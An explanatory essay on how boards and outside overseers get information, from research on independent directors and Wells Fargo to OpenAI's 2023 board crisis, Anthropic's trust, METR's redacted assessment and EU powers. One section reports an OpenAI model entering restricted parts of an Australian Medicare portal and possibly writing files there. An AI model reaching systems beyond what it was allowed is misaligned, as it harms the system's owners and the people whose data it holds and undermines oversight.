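Companies choose their directors partly in response to how the business is doing, so comparing companies with more and fewer independent directors says little about what the directors achieve. Rules introduced after Enron and other accounting scandals allow a better comparison. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Other rules from 1999 and 2002 required audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, to consist entirely of independent directors.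 Some companies had to change their boards, while others already complied. (Enron would have met the majority rule, since 11 of its 14 directors were independent.)

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the rules to measure how adding outside directors affected performance between 2000 and 2005. On average it made no clear difference. They then ranked companies by how hard it was for outsiders to learn about them. A company ranked as hard to understand if few financial analysts followed it, if those analysts disagreed, or if their profit forecasts turned out to be wrong. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, gives the effects of a 10% increase in the share of independent directors:

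| Measure of performance | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets) | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual stock return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

The average had hidden two opposite effects. But Tung points out that directors have much better access to a company than analysts do, so a business that puzzles analysts may be clear to its board. Managers can also influence analysts' forecasts. The result can't show whether CEOs withheld information from their new directors or some businesses are hard to explain to outsiders.

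#### Did companies become more open?

Duchin and colleagues treated the difficulty of learning about a company as fixed. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, used the 2003 rules to test whether that difficulty changes when the board's composition changes. At companies that did not already comply, the share of independent directors rose from 40% in 2000 to 58% in 2004. At companies that already complied, it rose from 72% to 74%.

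Dealers sell shares for slightly more than they pay, partly to protect themselves against traders who know more than they do. The study's main measure is the part of this gap that reflects unequal information, which shrank by about 6% at a typical company that had to change its board. Managers also published forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the company, but the quality of the accounts did not clearly improve.

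Other reforms were taking effect in the same years, so Armstrong and colleagues also looked at companies exempt from the majority rule because they had a controlling owner. They matched 328 of these with similar companies subject to the rule, where the information gap narrowed more. *The Effect of Board Independence on Information Asymmetry* also finds that more independent boards reduce differences in what investors know, and that analysts contribute more to this reduction than the companies' own voluntary disclosures.

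#### What this means for friendly boards

Armstrong and colleagues measured what investors know, so their findings do not necessarily contradict Adams and Ferreira's model, which predicts that a CEO may share less information privately with a more independent board. A company could publish more forecasts and still leave a failing project out of the board papers.

Armstrong and colleagues expect managers to keep damaging information from the board, so they argue that independent directors have good reason to want more public disclosure, which auditors, analysts and regulators can check. A published profit forecast also makes the internal budget behind it more believable, because managers face consequences for misleading investors. If this is right, the weak point of the friendly-boards model is its assumption that directors depend almost entirely on what the CEO chooses to tell them. Whether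 CEOs tell independent boards less remains untested.

Some evidence suggests that managers withheld information where they were powerful enough to resist. Their forecasts became less precise after the board changed at companies where insiders owned many shares, or where most of the independent directors had joined under the current CEO. Armstrong and colleagues found no such difference in their other measures of openness.

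A friendly board may also just be weak. Tung describes a study of 100 large US companies by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, which counted directors as socially tied to the CEO if they shared at least two background features, such as a university, military service or a home region. CEOs earned $3.3 million less a year on average where most directors had neither formal nor social ties to them. The extra pay that went with social ties also predicted worse performance later, which is hard to explain if friendlier boards were giving these CEOs better advice.

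### Distraction and distance

Many directors sit on several boards, and companies with very busy directors tend to perform worse. Busy directors may not be the cause, since a struggling company may find it hard to recruit anyone else.

*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) studies what happens after a director or CEO dies. Some of the surviving directors have to take on more committee work, which leaves them less time for the other companies they oversee. Share prices fell at those companies, even though they had nothing to do with the death. There was no such fall at companies whose directors also sat on the dead person's board but did not get extra committee work. The fall was larger when the distracted director was already busy or had an important role on the other board. Share prices reflect only what investors expected, not what the directors missed.

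Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, studied the opposite change, an increase in contact. Venture capital firms invest in young companies and often sit on their boards. New airline routes sometimes shortened the trip to a company after a firm had invested in it, so the shorter trip was not the reason for the investment. These companies then produced more innovation and were more likely to go public or find a buyer. In the researchers' survey, almost 90% of venture capitalists said that direct flights led them to interact more with their companies.

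Visits may help because visitors can talk to employees and see for themselves whether a product works, which makes them less dependent on the CEO's reports. But venture capitalists also give advice and make introductions, and the experiment cannot separate these benefits from better monitoring. Venture capitalists also have much more money at stake than ordinary outside directors, who might make less use of a shorter flight.

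### Wells Fargo

In September 2016, the bank Wells Fargo faced $185 million in fines because employees trying to increase sales figures had opened more than 1.5 million bank accounts and 500,000 credit cards without customers' consent. The bank fired 5,300 people and later agreed to pay $3 billion to settle further civil and criminal claims.

According to a 2017 review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the bank's regulators, the board had received regular reports since 2005 that violations of sales rules were the leading subject of complaints to the bank's internal ethics line. Hill and Nili conclude that the board had known about false sales figures for 11 years. That may go too far, because the number of complaints doesn't show how many accounts were false. The regulator admitted that it had missed warning signs too.

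The bank's independent directors published their investigation in April 2017. They said management had not presented sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014, and that its later reports did not convey the scale of the problem. They had learned only through the 2016 settlements that the bank had fired about 5,300 people. The directors had an interest in blaming management, but their account is compatible with the regulator's, because the complaints could have appeared in routine reports for years without any manager telling the board that they mattered.

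In February 2018, the Federal Reserve wrote to Stephen Sanger, who had led Wells Fargo's independent directors. Sanger was an experienced executive who had run the food company General Mills for 13 years. The Federal Reserve faulted him for not leading the directors in "pressing firm management for more information and action" even after he knew how serious the problems were, and called his performance "an example of ineffective oversight".

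The regulators therefore criticized how the board used the information it had. The ethics line worked as a fire alarm, but somebody still had to investigate. If the directors had asked each year how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations, they might have seen the scale of the problem without any extra reading.

Hill and Nili think the usual idea of director independence misses failures like the one at Wells Fargo, where managers pursued growth too aggressively. Independence is meant to stop managers from enriching themselves with the help of directors who owe them favors, but directors with no ties to managers can also go along with an overly aggressive pursuit of growth.

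### The argument that the gap is useful

Niamh Brennan, Collette Kirwan and John Redmond argue in Board Agenda, a magazine for directors, that boards need an information gap to work. If outside directors knew everything managers know, they could answer every important question themselves. Because directors know less, managers have to explain and defend their decisions to them.

Much of what managers know is tacit, meaning it comes from direct experience and is hard to put into words. A manager may sense that a supplier is unreliable without having written down why. When a director asks about the supplier, the manager has to state the reasons, and others can then examine them. On this view, directors should not try to learn everything managers know, because much of it cannot be passed on.

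The argument is a persuasive reply to people who want directors to know as much as managers do, but it does not show that a larger gap is better. A director has to know enough to notice that something needs explaining, and Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors made performance worse at the companies that were hardest to understand. Directors also have to ask questions. Wells Fargo's directors knew much less than its managers, but according to the Federal Reserve they did not press for more information. Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond accept that some boards fail because managers deliberately withhold information, and those managers can also give misleading answers.

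### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some evidence suggests that boards benefit from direct access to staff other than the CEO. In *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board*, Faleye (2015) found that the share of large US companies in the sample where the CEO was the only employee on the board rose from 36% in 1998 to 70% in 2011. Return on assets at these companies was 0.78 percentage points lower than at others, compared with an average of 9.7%, and Tobin's Q was 4.2% lower. The difference was greatest where outsiders found projects hard to evaluate and the company had less need of their advice. Faleye's main explanation is that directors no longer hear regularly from other senior executives, so the information they receive comes through the CEO.

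Companies chose these boards themselves, so the evidence is weaker than evidence from a rule change would be, although Faleye ran many checks for other explanations. Part of the loss also has a different cause, because new CEOs promoted from within did worse for their first two years if they had never sat on the board. The study concerns executives with board seats, and occasional meetings between directors and staff might achieve less.

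A powerful CEO may favor a board with no other employees. Research that Faleye cites suggests that such CEOs use these boards to appear accountable while becoming the directors' main link to the company. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* presents a model in which powerful CEOs who nominate their own directors may prefer a board that focuses more on monitoring than the one shareholders would choose.

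The evidence for internal audit is less direct. Internal auditors are employees who check the company's own records and procedures, often reporting to the audit committee. Almaqoushi and Powell (2017) found that companies with weak audit committees were more likely to have problems with internal controls and tended to have lower market values later. This is a correlation, and it concerns audit committees rather than internal auditors. Armstrong and colleagues found that the information gap among investors narrowed more at companies that had to make both the board and the audit committee more independent. But Wells Fargo's board received the complaint figures in reports on audit and security, so a separate channel does little good if nobody acts on the information.

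These studies offer little support for the popular recommendation to appoint specialist directors. Duchin and colleagues accounted for whether directors had financial expertise, worked at a university, or were executives or consultants elsewhere. According to Tung, none of these traits had a significant effect on performance. These categories are broad, though, and a director who understands a company's particular technology might still spot problems that an accountant would miss.

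Hill and Nili propose other changes, including term limits for directors, a duty to examine management's decisions critically, and a director assigned to disagree for a fixed term. They also suggest a "board suite", an office that would gather information for directors independently of management. The causal studies did not test any of these recommendations. Having directors work more hours would address the distraction that Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel measured, but NACD warns that directors who spend much more time at a company may no longer seem independent of it.

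## Who informs the outside overseers of AI companies

The directors of an AI company rely on its managers for information, much as other directors do, but they have fewer ways to check it. Analysts and customers can't test an unreleased model. The trustees, evaluators and governments that oversee these companies from outside have the same problem.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and did not answer to investors, which gave it more formal authority than nearly all other boards have had.

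In a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, Toner said that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This may explain why managers saw the release as routine, but it does not show that the managers told the board.

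Much of the case against Altman came from other executives. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, and that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not checked some of her claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The directors were getting information that did not come through the CEO, but they depended on two of his subordinates for it.

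The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its authority but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. This is compatible with Toner's account, since directors can stop trusting what a CEO tells them about safety without having found an unsafe product. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

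Sam Altman was back as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of the board dismissing him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and the directors had told them very little about why they dismissed him. The board had the right to do so, but it had no evidence it was willing to show the people whose cooperation it needed.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company indirectly, by choosing directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before the company's planned stock-market listing. The Trust filled four of the seven board seats, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, including the CEO, Dario Amodei, who could break ties. The Trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted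 the others, even if all three had agreed.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, began the process of selling shares to the public. According to an October 2026 Fortune article, the Trust will still elect a majority of the board, and trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that majority if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

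In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

Anthropic's trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell what documents the trustees may demand or how soon managers must supply them. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Such a rule could easily fail to cover a release like ChatGPT's, which OpenAI's managers treated as a minor research project. Trustees who learned of a danger would also have to act mainly through the directors they elect, who get most of their information from management.

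### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, saw much more of Anthropic than outside reviewers usually see of an AI company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the study took about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week each. That is more than three times the hours an independent director typically spends in a year overseeing all of a company's business.

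METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and received internal data on training, computing power and staffing, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

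Most of METR's team judged in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

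The internal data were valuable partly because employees' impressions differed so much from them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run, or find that their extra experiments lead nowhere.

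#### Two versions of the August report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

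Chan and Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public wording matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

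The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation plausibly explains the increase. Someone reading the public report would have thought that Anthropic's pace had less than doubled, but the private report would have left them unsure.

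In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

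#### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

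Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but he gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive. The concern about speeding up other developers is serious, because evidence of how a company doubled its rate of progress may also show others how to do it. But Anthropic would benefit commercially from the same redactions even if they did nothing for safety, and readers can't tell which redactions were necessary.

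METR has worked with Anthropic on different terms, and more access has not always meant that the public learns more.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, published October 20 | The internal report only | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, published November 5 | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |
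| Team working inside Anthropic, announced October 15 | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's | Can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made only minor changes to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the first review in the table, after Anthropic's feedback, and kept all their conclusions. But a reviewer who has seen only the company's own report has little confidential information to redact and little evidence that could contradict the report. METR knew more when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report because it had received some of the non-public evidence behind that report through other collaborations, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about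 automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey.

### The European Commission's powers

METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it, but the European Commission can demand information. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can require a company to hand over documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the company's software interface or even to source code.

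If the Commission finds a problem, it can order changes, restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine companies for supplying incomplete or misleading information, which creates what Lupia and McCubbins call a penalty for lying, but somebody still has to verify some of the answers.

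The Commission also has to know what to ask for. An official who had read only Anthropic's public August report might not have thought to request the calculation behind "not yet by a factor of 2". Outside experts can help. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these rules.

Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to give evaluators adequate access, information and time to design, run and analyze their tests. But the company normally chooses the evaluators and makes the first judgment about what is adequate, and a tight release schedule gives it a reason to set that standard low.

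### Eighty-four days in Australia

A government's legal powers are of little use until it knows that something has happened. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into restricted parts of a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 84 days later, on September 10 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

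OpenAI and the Australian government gave different accounts of the breach. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, and investigators were still examining it in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence that the model had reached personal records. The government could examine its own servers, so it did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI for the facts.

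OpenAI itself did not know about the breach for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*), so a strict reporting deadline might have done little to shorten the delay. The EU's code of practice, for example, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A government that wants to hear sooner also has to make sure companies monitor their own agents. The government may have caused some of the delay after the warning arrived. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

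### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a place to work and the use of internal tools.

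Evaluators who work inside a company can notice things that nobody would have put in a report. They can also follow up an odd result the same day, before a model is in wide use. This matters because a company's staff and research may rely on a model long before the public hears of it. A reviewer who waits for a risk report learns about such a model only when the company decides to write about it.

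#### What they should look for

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, although much of the discussion assumes that evaluators would verify them. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could join the debate about standards.

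Publishing evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful or merely friendly to the company, and a company that chooses its own evaluators may prefer a friendly one. The Anthropic assessment published far less evidence than readers would need to judge this, although METR described its methods and the gaps in its evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

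#### Cost

Six people working full-time would work more than 11,000 hours a year, and placing such a team in each of five companies would take 30 people. The companies could easily afford this. Anthropic alone had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. It would be harder to find 30 people who understand frontier AI research and don't already work for a company that does it. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who didn't have the conflict reviewed that person's work.

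Funding also affects an overseer's independence. METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. Its evaluators are therefore more independent than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA. But METR still needs the companies' permission to evaluate them again, and it has noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of the pressure to avoid such criticism.

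#### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators publish, since some of it could help criminals or competitors. But if an evaluator can't publish its evidence, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is more trustworthy and has seen enough evidence to judge.

One solution is to let someone else read the unredacted report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows. A legislature would probably need expert staff to understand the material, which might also leak. A regulator with its own specialists and a duty of confidentiality could check whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary, without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

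#### Favoring incumbents

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading companies, provide for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies would write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

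Sacks objected to the whole plan, and his argument is weaker against evaluators alone. A law could require evaluators only at companies that train the most capable models, and those companies already spend far more on computing power than six salaries would cost. If there were too few evaluators, a small company that reached that level would still have to wait for one, while established companies would already have theirs. Regulators could prevent this by letting newcomers train without an evaluator until one was available, but a newcomer's model might be the one that most needed checking.
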